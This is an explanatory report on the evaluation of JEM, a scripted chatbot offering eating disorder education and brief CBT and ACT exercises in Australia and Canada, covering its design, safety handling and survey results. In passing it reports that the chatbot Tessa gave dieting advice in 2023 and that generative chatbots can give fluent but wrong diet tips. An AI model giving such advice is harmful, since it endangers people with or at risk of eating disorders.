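# The JEM chatbot for eating disorder and body image education: its evaluation in Australia and Canada

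## Eating disorders, body image and the kind of help a chatbot can offer

JEM is a free chatbot that teaches people aged 13 and over about body image and eating disorders and leads them through self-help exercises of under five minutes each. Anyone can use it on a web page at any hour, without an account. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, evaluated its first six months of public use in Australia (January to June 2023) and Canada (September 2024 to March 2025). The 230 people who chose to fill in a feedback survey gave average satisfaction ratings of 76.1 out of 100 in Australia and 78.8 in Canada. People who rated their mood and body image before and after an exercise tended to give somewhat better ratings afterwards. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether JEM caused the improvement, and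 the study did not measure eating disorder symptoms.

Two of the four authors, Gemma Sharp and Hao Hu, work at Monash University in Melbourne. The other two, Sara Marini and Emily Tam, work at the National Eating Disorder Information Centre (NEDIC) in Toronto, which hosts the Canadian version. The journal *JMIR Human Factors* received the paper on 7 January 2026, accepted it on 25 June after peer review and published it on 20 July, when the Australian data were three years old. Sharp has a stake in the result. JEM started at Monash, but Sharp now owns and manages it, as Sharp and colleagues disclose. Sharp AI Psychology's *Technology Business*, a page for prospective customers, offers it under licence.

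### Eating disorders and body dissatisfaction

Eating disorders are mental illnesses that disturb how a person eats, and often how they think about food, weight and shape, badly enough to harm their health or daily life. In anorexia nervosa, a person restricts food and dreads gaining weight. In bulimia nervosa, a person binges and then tries to undo the binge, for example by vomiting. In binge eating disorder, a person binges without trying to undo it. The Butterfly Foundation's *Paying the Price, Second Edition* (2024) estimates that nearly two thirds of Australians with an eating disorder have none of these three. Most of them have an "other specified" or "unspecified" eating disorder, diagnoses for illness that does not meet the criteria for the better-known disorders. Anorexia accounts for about 4% of cases but three quarters of health system spending on eating disorders.

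Eating disorders arise from a mix of biology, psychology and social pressure. Body dissatisfaction, meaning unhappiness with one's size, shape or looks, is among the best-studied risk factors. *Risk factors for eating disorders*, a 2023 rapid review, describes an eight-year study of adolescent girls in which those more dissatisfied with their bodies were more likely to develop an eating disorder later. Following people over time shows which came first, but genes or family life could still cause both the dissatisfaction and the illness.

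*The association between body dissatisfaction, depression, eating disorders and BMI* (Costantini, Eley and colleagues, 2025) used data on 2,183 twins. Across the whole sample, each extra point of body dissatisfaction at 16 was associated with 1.80 more points on a scale of eating disorder symptoms at 21. Identical twins share their genes and their childhood home, so neither can explain a difference between them. Within identical pairs, the association shrank by about half, to 0.96 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.77). Genes therefore probably account for part of the link. The remainder fits the idea that dissatisfaction is itself a cause, though some experience that only one twin had could also explain it. The best argument for a chatbot that works on body image is that easing dissatisfaction early might prevent some illness, but this depends on dissatisfaction being a cause, which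 is still uncertain.

### How many people are ill, and how many get treatment

The usual estimate is that 1.1 million people in Australia, or 4.45% of everyone aged five and over, had an eating disorder in the 2022–23 financial year. Roukos (2026) still used this figure in April 2026, in *Detecting eating disorders and exploring treatment pathways*. It comes from a model that the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics built for the Butterfly Foundation. Deloitte averaged the results of a study of about 5,700 people in one Australian state with those of an international pooled analysis, then took the age pattern from a third study and from hospital admissions. In this model, two thirds of those affected are female, prevalence peaks between ages 15 and 19, and 27% of those affected are 19 or younger, up from 15% in 2012.

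Eating Disorders Victoria's *Eating Disorder Trends in Victoria 2026* (2026) reports more than 40 emergency department visits a week for eating disorders in the state in March and April 2026, a rate last reached at the height of the state's COVID lockdowns. Visits can rise because more people are ill or because more of those who are ill seek help, and the charity cautions against reading such trends as changes in prevalence.

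Canada's data are worse. Raffoul, Nicula and colleagues (2025), in *A call for increased measurement of eating disorders and disordered eating*, found that federal surveys asked adults about an eating disorder diagnosis in 2012 and not again until 2022. The question gave anorexia and bulimia as examples and left out more common disorders. Estimates therefore vary with the sample: 0.47% of people reported a diagnosis in a 2002 national survey, 2.2% to 4.5% of 3,043 adolescents met diagnostic criteria in another study, and 8% to 15% of a community sample aged 15 to 71 reported clinically significant problems. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the federal research funder, gives a figure of 1.4 million affected young people in *More than 1.4 million Canadian youth have an eating disorder*. CMHA Windsor-Essex, a branch of the Canadian Mental Health Association, gives more than 1.7 million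 people of all ages in *Eating Disorders Awareness Week* (2026). These two figures are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that young people make up over four fifths of those affected.

The evidence for a treatment gap is firmer, because all the estimates of how many people get care are low. According to Eating Disorders Victoria, about three in ten Australians with an eating disorder get treatment, and they take more than five years to reach it. In Canada, Raffoul and colleagues cite an estimate that 76.8% of people with a diagnosable disorder never receive care. CIHR reports that 25% of affected young people get appropriate treatment. UHN, the Toronto hospital network that includes NEDIC, reports that about 10% of people get timely care. Much of the difference between these figures comes from whether they measure any care, appropriate care or timely care.

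Some of the obstacles are in the health system. Treatment costs money, specialists are far from many rural towns, and waiting lists are long. In Australia, a person without a formal diagnosis cannot claim the Medicare rebate for eating disorder care. People who had been ill told the Butterfly Foundation that strict criteria had delayed their diagnosis or prevented them from getting one.

But most of the delay comes earlier, before the person has asked anyone for help. Stadler, Moessner and colleagues (2025), in *Why Young People With Eating Disorder Symptoms Do Not Seek Help*, drew on a screening of 9,796 German students aged 12 to 25. Of the 1,273 with substantial eating disorder symptoms, 77.3% had never sought formal help for any mental health problem, even though talking to a teacher or family doctor counted. The researchers note that earlier research most often identifies stigma and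 shame as barriers. *Bridging the gap*, a small 2025 pilot of a digital programme for adults with binge eating, found several barriers even among people who had eventually found a programme. Of 30 participants, 26 named shame and 21 had not known whom to approach. Of the 28 who answered about earlier attempts to get help, 24 had met discouragingly long waiting lists.

*Early intervention for eating disorders*, a 2024 review, describes a meta-analysis of 24 factors related to help-seeking. Only two were associated with significantly less help-seeking: believing that others could not help, and denying or not perceiving how serious the disorder was. Better information might change both, but it would not be enough for everyone. In a study of 137 women with marked eating concerns, also described in the review, 85% thought seeking help would be useful, but only 39% had sought it from a professional.

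A free, anonymous chatbot can ease some of these barriers. Users do not have to wait in a queue or face the embarrassment of telling another person, and the chatbot can explain the warning signs and where to go next. It does not add therapists or clinic places, so a person who follows its advice may still join a long waiting list. According to UHN, NEDIC introduced JEM after calls and chats to its helpline surged during the pandemic. The helpline, which has human staff, continues alongside JEM.

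### The therapies behind the exercises

JEM's content comes from four established approaches. Beilharz, Sukunesan and colleagues (2021) explain the choice in *Development of a Positive Body Image Chatbot (KIT) With Young People*, their account of JEM's first version, KIT.

Psychoeducation is structured information about a mental health condition, its signs and its treatment. A short lesson might explain that men get eating disorders too and end with a list of places to ask for help. Earlier research links psychoeducation to small improvements in body image, and to larger ones when it is combined with other exercises.

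Cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT) is based on the idea that thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another, so changing one can change the others. A typical exercise teaches people to spot unhelpful thinking styles. For example, someone whose friend has not answered a message might think "she must be annoyed with me", recognize this as mind-reading, and list other explanations, such as that the friend is at work or her phone is flat.

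Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) teaches people to let unwelcome thoughts be present without obeying them, and to act on what they value. In an exercise called cognitive defusion, a person turns "I'm not good enough" into "I'm having the thought that I'm not good enough". This is meant to give them some distance from the thought without arguing about whether it is true.

Mindfulness is the practice of noticing the present moment without judging it. In mindful breathing, a person focuses on their breath for a minute or so, notices when their mind wanders, and brings it back without self-criticism.

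A version of CBT has the strongest evidence of any therapy across the range of eating disorders, but the evidence is for full courses of treatment. Australia's Medicare plan for eating disorders subsidizes up to 40 sessions a year with a mental health clinician. JEM offers microinterventions, which are single self-help exercises that each take less than five minutes. Although the success of the full therapy is a good reason to borrow from it, it is poor evidence that a borrowed exercise works on its own.

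### One message, two kinds of chatbot

Suppose a worried sister types: "My brother won't eat dinner with us any more, is that a warning sign?"

A rule-based chatbot can only send replies its makers wrote in advance. The makers draw up a fixed list of meanings, called intents, such as "wants to know the warning signs" and "wants a breathing exercise", and write sample phrasings for each. Software compares the sister's sentence with the samples and assigns it to the closest intent, a step known as intent matching. If the closest intent is warning signs, the chatbot sends the script for that intent. Her mention of her brother and the dinner table helps determine which script she gets, but the wording is the same for everyone. When JEM finds no match, it sends a stock reply that says it is "just a simple bot", points to its buttons and gives contacts for crisis services.

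A generative chatbot, such as ChatGPT, composes each reply with a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Given the sister's sentence, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The reply can mention her brother and include a question about how long this has been going on and a suggestion for how to raise it with him. If she asks again tomorrow, the wording will probably differ. The company can steer the model through training and instructions, but no clinician reviews the reply before she reads it.

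A rule-based chatbot usually fails by giving a useless answer, such as showing someone worried about a sibling a page for people worried about themselves. A generative chatbot can produce something fluent, personal and wrong, including diet tips for a person whom dieting could harm. Scripts protect users only as long as the software keeps to them. Tessa, an American chatbot that was supposed to be rule-based, gave dieting advice in 2023.

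According to NEDIC's *JEM*, a question-and-answer page for users, the chatbot uses AI to match typed messages with existing prompts and cannot come up with responses of its own. Sharp AI Psychology advertises its products as "artificial intelligence (AI)–based interventions", which is accurate in this narrow sense but easy to misread because most people now take an AI chatbot to be a generative one. Good results for JEM are weak evidence about a generative chatbot like ChatGPT, and vice versa.

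### What each kind of evidence can show

Research on JEM and its relatives takes several forms, and they support quite different claims.

- In a focus group, researchers show a few people a design and discuss it with them. This reveals what confuses or appeals to them, but not whether the product works.
- A user survey shows what the people who answered thought. JEM's respondents were a self-selected sample: they chose to answer, and may differ from the many users who did not.
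- With before-and-after ratings, people score how they feel, do an exercise and score themselves again. The scores show whether feelings moved in those few minutes. A short rest, or the wish to give a helpful answer, could move them too.
- A randomized controlled trial assigns people by chance to the treatment or to a comparison condition, so that the groups start out alike on average and a later difference can be put down to the treatment. Nobody ran one on JEM before its Australian launch. Trial participants may also differ from the people who turn up on a public website.
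- A report from public use, often from a user or a journalist, can prove that a failure is possible. It cannot show how common the failure is, and a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.
- In a structured test, researchers put prepared questions to a chatbot and score the replies against a standard. They learn what the software produces, not what it does to the person reading, and the result can go out of date when the company changes the model.

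## How JEM was designed and how it works

### KIT, the first version

The idea behind JEM dates from 2018, when Gemma Sharp was treating people with eating disorders and coaching them in coping with social media. In the Butterfly Foundation's *KIT the Chatbot's First Year of Life*, Sharp recalls a client who found these skills useful in the consulting room but never thought of them while looking at "perfect" bodies online. Sharp wanted a tool people could open at that moment, on the same screen.

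Work on KIT, the first version of JEM, began in 2019. Researchers at Monash University and Swinburne University of Technology wrote the conversations with the Butterfly Foundation, Australia's national charity for body image and eating disorders. A chatbot company, Proxima, built the software, and a design studio drew the character. *Changing the chatter on body image* (Sharp, 2021) lists the funders as the AMP Foundation, the Bupa Health Foundation, the Cooperative Research Centres Association and Monash.

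Before they had a prototype, the team held online forums with parents and with young people aged 13 to 18 who had experienced body image concerns or an eating disorder. Although KIT was also for adults, the team chose this age range because it wanted the youngest users to be able to follow the text. The forums led to shorter, more conversational wording and helped shape the decision tree, which maps which reply leads to which.

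### The focus groups of October 2020

Beilharz and colleagues then showed the prototype to six focus groups over two weeks in October 2020. They had advertised on Butterfly's social media pages for people in Australia with experience of these problems, and invited those who replied based on their availability. Seventeen young people aged 13 to 18 took part in four of the groups, and eight parents or carers aged 46 to 57 took part in the other two. Each group met once on Zoom, for an average of 75 minutes, and each participant received an A$30 voucher. Sharp and Francesca Beilharz, both clinical psychologists, led the discussions and asked open questions, such as how likely people were to recommend KIT and how easily they had found what they were looking for.

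The character was very popular. KIT was a smiling head with arms, no body and no obvious gender. People with eating disorders often compare their own body with any other they see, so a mascot with a body could have done harm. One parent group said "the less body parts the better". A gender-diverse 17-year-old said, "I felt seen by this little character drawing". The young people wanted the drawing to keep appearing between messages because it made the exchange feel like a conversation, even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

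Participants were less happy with the amount of text. A 15-year-old said the information was good but "all kind of piled onto you". Participants suggested several short bubbles instead of one long one, emojis as bullet points, and a "click for more" button for anyone who wanted detail. Earlier research on mental health chatbots had mostly found the opposite complaint, that conversations were too short or shallow. Beilharz and colleagues suggest that KIT may differ because so much of its content is information.

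Participants also wanted a warmer tone. The prototype gave facts in formal language, and several people wanted it to acknowledge the user first, with a line such as "I'm really glad that you've reached out to us". Parents agreed, since many had felt frightened and alone, but they did not want the team to soften the facts about a potentially fatal illness.

Young people mostly preferred buttons to typing, because someone who cannot put a problem into words may not know what to type. Some, however, said that too many buttons at once gave them "decision fatigue". Parents tended to come with a particular question and also wanted to be able to type it. Some young people and parents had tried other chatbots that misunderstood them, and did not expect this one to be much better.

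Some parents wanted more than KIT could offer. One mother had hoped for a survey that would tell her whether her son was ill: "I just want to know if he's okay." The researchers explained that, for the moment, KIT could only provide information and coping skills. Parents thought it would help to explain these limits at the start of the conversation.

Most of these faults were easy to fix. But the participants were discussing a prototype with two of its designers, which makes blunt criticism awkward. A few had already contributed to the earlier forums, and most were white. None was using KIT as intended, alone on a phone after feeling bad on Instagram. The team revised KIT in response to the comments but does not report showing the new version to another group. There was little time to do so, since KIT went public within about five weeks of the last discussion.

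### KIT's first year and the move to JEM

Butterfly launched KIT on its website and on Facebook Messenger on 18 November 2020. More than 10,000 people used it in the first six months, and 20,000 in the first year. Butterfly counted 111,000 messages in that year, including those KIT sent. That is five or six messages per person, so the average user probably read a greeting and pressed one or two buttons. By then KIT taught 19 coping skills, of which the most popular was managing unhelpful thoughts.

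Sharp and colleagues studied JEM's first six months in each country, partly so that the chatbot would be equally new to users in both. But KIT, a very similar chatbot, had already been public in Australia for two years. In *Perceived Barriers and Facilitators of Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary on AI in eating disorder care, Sharp treats KIT and JEM as versions of one chatbot that has been freely available since 2020.

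The team had also been collecting data from the public. In its anniversary article, Butterfly thanked people who had filled in KIT's feedback surveys. In a 2023 podcast interview, Seriously Social's *Chatbots and body image*, Sharp said that fewer than 2% of the pilot's users identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The 2026 paper does not report KIT's survey results, and it describes satisfaction in public use as not yet investigated. JEM's survey may be the first full account of public satisfaction, although the team had already surveyed KIT's users.

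The Telematics Trust, which funds educational technology in Victoria, partly funded a successor. Monash University announced a A$50,000 grant in October 2022 and promised "much more sophisticated conversational AI" (*Second generation AI chatbot for positive body image being funded*, 2022). JEM opened on a Monash web page in January 2023.

JEM runs on Google Dialogflow, a commercial service for building chatbots, but people write all of its replies. When KIT was launched, Butterfly's helpline manager described users choosing from a series of buttons. JEM accepts both buttons and typed text, which is roughly what the parents had asked for in 2020. Dialogflow recorded 6,862 sessions and 39,184 interactions in JEM's first six months in Australia. These figures do not show whether JEM was more popular than KIT, because Butterfly counted the people who used KIT, while Dialogflow counts sessions.

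### A conversation, step by step

Users see a warning before they start. The Australian page, Sharp Group's *Body Image and Eating Disorder Prevention Chatbot JEM®*, says that nobody monitors the conversation and tells people to call 000 or go to an emergency room in an emergency. The Canadian page, NEDIC's *Hi there! You've found JEM®*, gives the number of the national suicide crisis helpline, 9-8-8. Users then click a speech bubble in the corner of the page.

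In Canada, JEM first asks the user's age. If the user enters an age under 13, JEM asks them to find an adult who can help them use it. There is no login, so JEM cannot verify the answer.

The next step is to find out who needs help. KIT offered two buttons, "help for me" and "help for another", and JEM still serves both groups. KIT's two routes shared much of their content, but the one for helpers had more about warning signs and treatment. It also had a section on support for the helpers themselves, because looking after someone with an eating disorder can be exhausting.

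After that, the user presses a button or types a message. Dialogflow uses intent matching to choose a script for a typed message. NEDIC advises people to type something close to the prompts on the screen, which suggests that the matching is not very flexible. In practice, typing is another way to choose from the same options, and it suits people who know what they want and would rather not search a menu.

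The match may lead to information about, for example, the types of eating disorders, how common they are, their causes, their effects on the body or how to look for help. JEM shows a content warning before topics that may upset some users. In Canada, many replies direct users to longer resources on NEDIC's website.

Users can also choose from a menu of ten microinterventions. Each follows a fixed sequence of messages with text, images, audio and video. Young people asked for TikTok-style videos, so Sharp's team kept each video between one and three minutes long and used infographics instead of academics talking to the camera. Users can repeat a microintervention as often as they like or return to the menu to choose another.

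When nothing matches the user's question, JEM sends a stock reply. The Canadian version can also direct the user to NEDIC's helpline or live chat, where a person can answer the question.

### One exercise as an example

The "Managing unhelpful thoughts" exercise combines techniques from CBT and ACT. The example below takes its fixed sequence and general techniques from Sharp and colleagues' description, but its situation and wording are invented.

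A 16-year-old has a pool party on Saturday and keeps thinking, "Everyone is going to stare at my stomach." She opens JEM's menu and picks the exercise. She first reads that many people have thoughts like this before a party and that it makes sense to find them upsetting. The next message explains what CBT therapists call fortune-telling, the habit of treating a prediction as though it had already come true. She reads two short examples and recognizes her own thought in them.

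A third message asks what she remembers from the last party. She remembers the music and an argument about pizza. She cannot picture anyone else's stomach, and it occurs to her that the others may not remember hers.

JEM then shows her a one-minute ACT video that suggests repeating the thought in the voice of a cartoon character. She may still believe the thought, but it is harder to act on when it sounds ridiculous. JEM ends by asking what she would like to do on Saturday even if she still has the thought, and she decides to talk to a friend she has not seen since the holidays. The exercise takes about four minutes.

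JEM never evaluates what a user thinks. If she typed that two girls had laughed at her body at the last party, a therapist would drop the exercise and ask about the bullying. JEM's exercises have no branches, so she would get the same next message as someone who remembered only the pizza. A question about the last party could make things worse for her.

A fixed sequence lets clinicians and people who have had eating disorders check every sentence before anyone uses the chatbot. Sharp said in the podcast interview that the group that helped design the chatbot had reviewed every word of its dialogue.

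### What happens when someone may be in danger

A user in crisis can press a button marked "Get Urgent Help Now". JEM replies with contact details for 24-hour crisis services in the user's country.

Dialogflow also checks typed messages for phrases that suggest suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it detects one, JEM stops the normal conversation and sends the same contacts. The stock reply for unmatched messages also includes them, so someone who expresses despair in words the software does not recognize will still see a phone number. But if Dialogflow matched a veiled remark about not wanting to be here any more to a question about social media, the user would get advice on that topic instead. Sharp and colleagues do not report how often the software misses a risky message or reacts to a harmless one.

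JEM can do little after it has sent the contacts. Nobody reads the conversation as it happens, and users are anonymous, so JEM cannot alert a doctor or a parent. In the podcast interview, Sharp accepted that a chatbot cannot manage someone who is dangerously ill and cut off from their family. It can advise that person to go to hospital, but nobody will know whether they went. However, anonymity may make JEM acceptable to people who would never give their name to a clinic, and some of them may be the people who most need help.

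JEM's owner, Sharp, is also its clinical safety officer, according to NEDIC's page. The page includes praise from a director of the Consortium for Research in Eating Disorders, a charity that Sharp founded. The Mental Health Commission of Canada provided a more independent check. It assessed JEM under its framework for mental health apps and includes it in *MHCC Assessed Mental Health Apps*. Such approval is useful to a helpline deciding whether to host a chatbot, but it cannot replace a trial.

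### Why JEM came out without a trial

The public got access to the chatbot before anyone had tested whether it worked. Sharp and colleagues explain that they were developing it during the pandemic, when many people needed support and health services often fast-tracked new projects. In *Meet KIT*, Monash University's launch announcement, Butterfly's helpline manager reported a "huge increase in demand" since the pandemic began.

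This was a fair reason in November 2020. A trial would have delayed KIT by many months, and KIT's content was mostly standard information and coping skills that therapists already taught. For many users, the alternative was no help or whatever advice they happened to see on social media.

It is a weaker reason for releasing JEM untested in January 2023. By then KIT had been public for more than two years, and Beilharz and colleagues had written in 2021 that its efficacy still needed evaluation. The team could have invited some of its thousands of users into a trial in which half used the chatbot and the rest read a page with the same information. It later ran a randomized trial of ED ESSI, another of its chatbots, so it was capable of this kind of research.

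Sharp and colleagues also point out that trials can be artificial and that trial results may not hold for the wider public. This is a good reason to study JEM in public use as well as in a trial, and they agree that JEM still needs controlled research.

### How Canada adapted it

NEDIC learned of JEM through its contacts with similar organizations abroad and was the first to adapt it for another country. According to UHN, NEDIC removed Australian expressions, added new images and had one of its support workers re-record the coping skills videos. It also linked the conversations to its own resources and replaced the Australian crisis contacts with Canadian ones. Sharp and colleagues report no major differences in content or technology. Similar results in the two countries would therefore show that much the same product appeals to similar people in both. That would be less impressive than success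 with a redesigned version or a very different population.

NEDIC opened JEM quietly in September 2024 and announced it on 4 November, describing it as a way for people who "might not be ready to speak to a person about their struggles" to find resources (NEDIC, 2024). In its first six months, JEM had 1,332 sessions and 5,370 interactions, or about four interactions per session, compared with nearly six in Australia. Limited publicity during the first two months of the study period may partly explain the lower number of sessions.

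The two hosts describe JEM's purpose somewhat differently. The Australian page calls it a "prevention chatbot", although no study has tested whether JEM prevents eating disorders. NEDIC presents it mainly as an easier way to navigate a large website, a claim that needs much less evidence.

### Beside a human helpline

NEDIC's helpline and live chat served about 3,500 people a year before the pandemic and now serve more than 6,000. Two thirds of them choose chat, and 40% of the traffic comes in the evening or at weekends. Staff are available 66 hours a week, with service until 9 p.m. Eastern time from Monday to Thursday. JEM is available at all times, including the 102 hours a week when staff are not.

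JEM can also help while the helpline is open, because some people do not want to talk to anyone yet. They can look up the warning signs in private and move to live chat if they want a conversation. A helpline worker can then ask what has changed, notice hesitation, and help them find a suitable clinic or therapist, none of which JEM can do.

It is harder to establish whether people make that move. Sharp said in the podcast interview that some users had told the team the chatbot was all they needed, while others had gone on to ring a helpline and then see someone in person. These anecdotes are encouraging, but JEM keeps no record linking a session to a later call. A drop in calls after a helpline introduced a chatbot would not show whether people had found what they needed or had given up.

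### What people wanted from ED ESSI

The same team took a more cautious approach with ED ESSI, a chatbot for adults waiting for eating disorder treatment. It delivers a single-session intervention (a complete programme of support designed to be used once) that takes about half an hour. The user works through seven sections, including education about eating disorders, a diagram of what keeps their own illness going, and a small goal to work on before treatment starts.

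*Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a design process that ran from April 2022 to May 2023 with seven psychologists and ten adults who had recovered from an eating disorder. The researchers first interviewed participants one-to-one about whether such a chatbot was a good idea, then held three rounds of workshops to define it, try out sample dialogue and test a working prototype. Former patients and psychologists attended separate workshops so that the former patients could speak freely about bad experiences with professionals.

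Participants raised safety from the first interviews onwards, although it had not emerged as a theme in KIT's focus groups. One psychologist accepted that a chatbot could assess risk but asked what it would do if it found any. Former patients worried that it would not recognize how ill someone was. The researchers think safety mattered more here because ED ESSI would be part of clinical treatment. Having psychologists among the participants may also have contributed.

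ED ESSI responds to risk much more strongly than JEM does. When it detects a serious medical or psychiatric risk, it can end the session, tell the user to go to an emergency department and alert their doctor. Users agree to this before they begin. This requires knowing who the user is and who is treating them, so JEM could not do the same without giving up its users' anonymity.

Both groups strongly supported scripted replies as the safest choice. Some participants mentioned documented harms from generative AI, and the researchers give Tessa as an example. That example may be the researchers' own, because the last workshops took place in May 2023 and Sharp dates Tessa's failure to June. The participants did not compare ED ESSI with a generative version, so their support shows what they considered safe, which matters for whether they would use a chatbot, but does not measure how safe each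 kind is.

Participants also discussed whether a machine could show empathy. One psychologist asked whether validation from a chatbot could ever be the same as the company of another person. Drawing on this work and on KIT, Sharp argues that a chatbot should not pretend to have feelings. A message such as "I know how you feel" sounds false to people who know they are talking to software. The chatbot can instead tell them that many people find the first step hard and that it is good they have come, which gives some of the same comfort.

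As with KIT, the sample was small and some of the designers were present. Everyone with personal experience of an eating disorder had recovered, and people who are still ill and waiting for help might be less patient with a half-hour programme. The team later tested ED ESSI in a randomized trial, with promising results for people on waiting lists.

### What clinicians wanted from AI

Clinicians outside the team have broader hopes for AI, many of which have little to do with chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, Maas, Franssen and colleagues (2025) report on two focus groups held at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands in September 2024. The groups lasted about an hour and included 16 clinical professionals and six AI specialists, who discussed software that could write up notes, carry out intake interviews, detect when a treatment was not working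 or warn a patient whose stress was rising.

Participants insisted most on safety and accuracy. One clinician said a chatbot's answer to a question about bingeing or vomiting had to be correct, because the wrong tips could hurt someone. The researchers recorded 13 comments about this, but 12 came from the same group, so a few talkative people may account for much of the emphasis. Both groups wanted tools to be scientifically tested before clinicians use them, and wanted a human to check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it.

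JEM only partly meets these wishes, because people review its scripts in advance but nobody supervises the conversations. This seems reasonable for general information, since people can read a reviewed page about warning signs without a clinician present. It is less suitable when a user describes something the script did not anticipate.

The evidence from Eindhoven is limited because the organizers had planned a brainstorming meeting, some participants also co-wrote the paper, and no patients took part. Participants disagreed about timing. Several complained that clinical testing is so slow that the technology has changed by the time it ends. One AI specialist described the usual practice in their field: "we first put the tool there, right, and then you see what happens". JEM's release followed much the same order, although its makers had first put considerable effort into deciding what it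 could say.

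## What users said in the feedback survey

JEM offers a "Provide Feedback" option during conversations. In the chatbot's first six months in each country, 122 people in Australia and 108 in Canada chose it and completed the survey. Everything Sharp and colleagues report about satisfaction comes from these 230 responses.

### How the survey worked

The option led to a questionnaire on Qualtrics, a commercial survey service. It was voluntary, anonymous and unpaid, and users could ignore it and keep chatting. People who opened it first read about the study and clicked a button to consent. Monash University's ethics committee approved the research for both countries.

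Anyone aged 16 or over could consent alone. Respondents aged 13 to 15 had to confirm online that a parent or guardian had agreed, which the researchers could not verify because the survey was anonymous. The committee considered this proportionate for low-risk research, but it probably affected who answered. A 14-year-old who has told nobody about her eating can use JEM in secret, but she has to ask a parent before she can answer the survey honestly. Some teenagers in her position will have given up, and others will have confirmed permission they didn't have. Sharp and colleagues do not report how many respondents were under 16.

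The questionnaire had four parts. People first answered questions about themselves. They then said why they had used JEM, whether they had found what they were looking for and whether they intended to seek further support. In the third part, they rated their satisfaction on a slider from 0 to 100 and could add a short comment. The last part was the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire about how easy a product is to use.

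Qualtrics used cookies to discourage people from answering twice, but someone with a second device could still do so. The 230 responses may come from slightly fewer than 230 people, although nobody had a financial reason to send in extra ones. About 80% of those who started the survey finished it, and the analysis leaves out the nearly 60 people who gave up partway.

### Who answered

Respondents averaged 21.0 years old in Australia and 22.8 in Canada. Australian ages ranged from 13 to 64, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 12 years. Since the youngest respondent was only eight years below the average, this wide spread suggests many teenagers and a smaller number of much older adults. Canadian ages had a narrower range, from 14 to 43.

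About 81% of respondents in each country were girls or women, and about 11% were nonbinary. Around 30% described themselves as lesbian, gay, bisexual, queer or asexual. Only 13 respondents (just under 6%) were boys or men, whereas Deloitte's model implies that about a third of Australians with an eating disorder are male. Perhaps few boys and men used JEM, or few of those who did gave feedback. Thirteen responses are too few to judge how well JEM suits boys and men.

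The survey's ethnicity question differed between the two countries. In Australia, 25.4% called themselves culturally and linguistically diverse, an Australian term for people from minority cultural or language backgrounds. In Canada, 75.0% were European or White and 11.1% preferred not to answer. The remaining 15 people were African or Black, Latin American, East Asian or "mixed", and the demographic table lists no Indigenous or South Asian respondents. Every Canadian count in the table is a multiple of three, and Sharp and colleagues do not explain why.

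Sharp and colleagues suggested in the abstract they submitted in January 2026 that JEM's content had "translated effectively across diverse populations". They dropped this claim from the published version, which was sensible because the two groups of respondents were very alike apart from living in different countries.

### Why people used JEM and what they found

| | Australia (122 responses) | Canada (108 responses) |
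|---|---|---|
| **Reasons for using JEM (more than one allowed)** | | |
| Might have an eating disorder | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| Trouble finding information elsewhere | 26.2% | 26.9% |
| Curious about the chatbot | 23.8% | 25.0% |
| Chatbots do not judge | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| Not ready to speak to a real person | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| **Found the information they wanted** | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| **Intended to seek further support** | | |
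| Yes | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| Maybe | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| No | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| Already had support | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| **Average satisfaction (0 to 100)** | 76.1 | 78.8 |
| **Average System Usability Scale score (0 to 100)** | 86.5 | 89.5 |

More than half of the respondents (132 of 230) thought they might have an eating disorder. The survey did not screen them for one, so the number who had one is unknown. Still, the label "prevention chatbot" on JEM's Australian page does not fit these respondents well. Someone who is already ill needs help recognizing the illness and finding treatment, so JEM's information may matter more to them than its exercises.

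NEDIC announced JEM as a resource for people who might not be ready to speak to a person, but surprisingly few of its survey respondents, nine of 108, gave privacy as a reason for using it. About three times as many said they had trouble finding information elsewhere. Perhaps shame matters less to JEM's users than its makers expected, and people mostly want a quicker way to find information. But the users who care most about privacy may also be the least willing to fill in a survey, in which case the privacy figure is too low.

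The published list of reasons does not include worry about someone else, even though JEM has material for parents and friends. Readers therefore cannot tell how many respondents wanted help for a child or partner, or whether those respondents were as satisfied as people who wanted help for themselves.

About 92% of respondents said they had found the information they wanted, which is encouraging for a chatbot with a fixed set of scripts. The survey did not test whether they understood or remembered the answers. People who could not find their topic may also have left before they reached the survey.

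### Intending to seek help

About two thirds of respondents intended to seek further support, and another eighth said "maybe". Sharp and colleagues suggest that JEM could help people consider further support, which is plausible because it explains the warning signs and tells people where to find support. But respondents reported their intentions only once, after using the chatbot, so the survey cannot show whether JEM changed those intentions.

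A student who had already decided to ring her doctor might have opened JEM to find out what to say, then ticked "yes" in the survey. JEM may well have made the call easier, but it did not give her the idea. Many respondents could have been like her, because people who suspect they have an eating disorder and look for information are often already thinking about help.

A "no" is also hard to interpret. One person might say no because JEM discouraged her by making treatment sound frightening, while another might reasonably say no because JEM had reassured them about mild worries.

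Even a real change in intention might not lead to treatment, since many people who believe help would be useful still do not seek it. To find out what JEM adds, researchers could ask people about their intentions before and after using it, compare them with people who read the same information on a web page, and check months later who had made an appointment. This follow-up would require some users to give up their anonymity.

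### Satisfaction and the written comments

The average satisfaction rating was 76.1 in Australia and 78.8 in Canada, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ratings varied more in Australia, with a standard deviation of 22.7 points against 14.3 in Canada. The lowest rating was 20 in Australia and 30 in Canada.

These scores are good, but it is hard to say how good, because there is no table of other products' scores to compare them with. Sharp and colleagues wrote the satisfaction question for their own chatbots, and they acknowledge that the survey's own questions were not designed as a stand-alone psychological measure. Users might also give high ratings because they like the idea of a free chatbot about eating disorders, even if they got little from this one.

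Only 28 people explained their rating, 16 in Australia and 12 in Canada, and none wrote more than 30 words. Sharp sorted the comments into themes and Hao Hu reviewed the sorting. A comment could fall under several themes. Eighteen people mentioned helpful information and 16 said JEM was easy to use. Seven liked the character, which had also been the most popular part of KIT in the focus groups. Four Canadians liked the friendly tone, so the warmer wording that young people and parents had asked for in 2020 may have worked.

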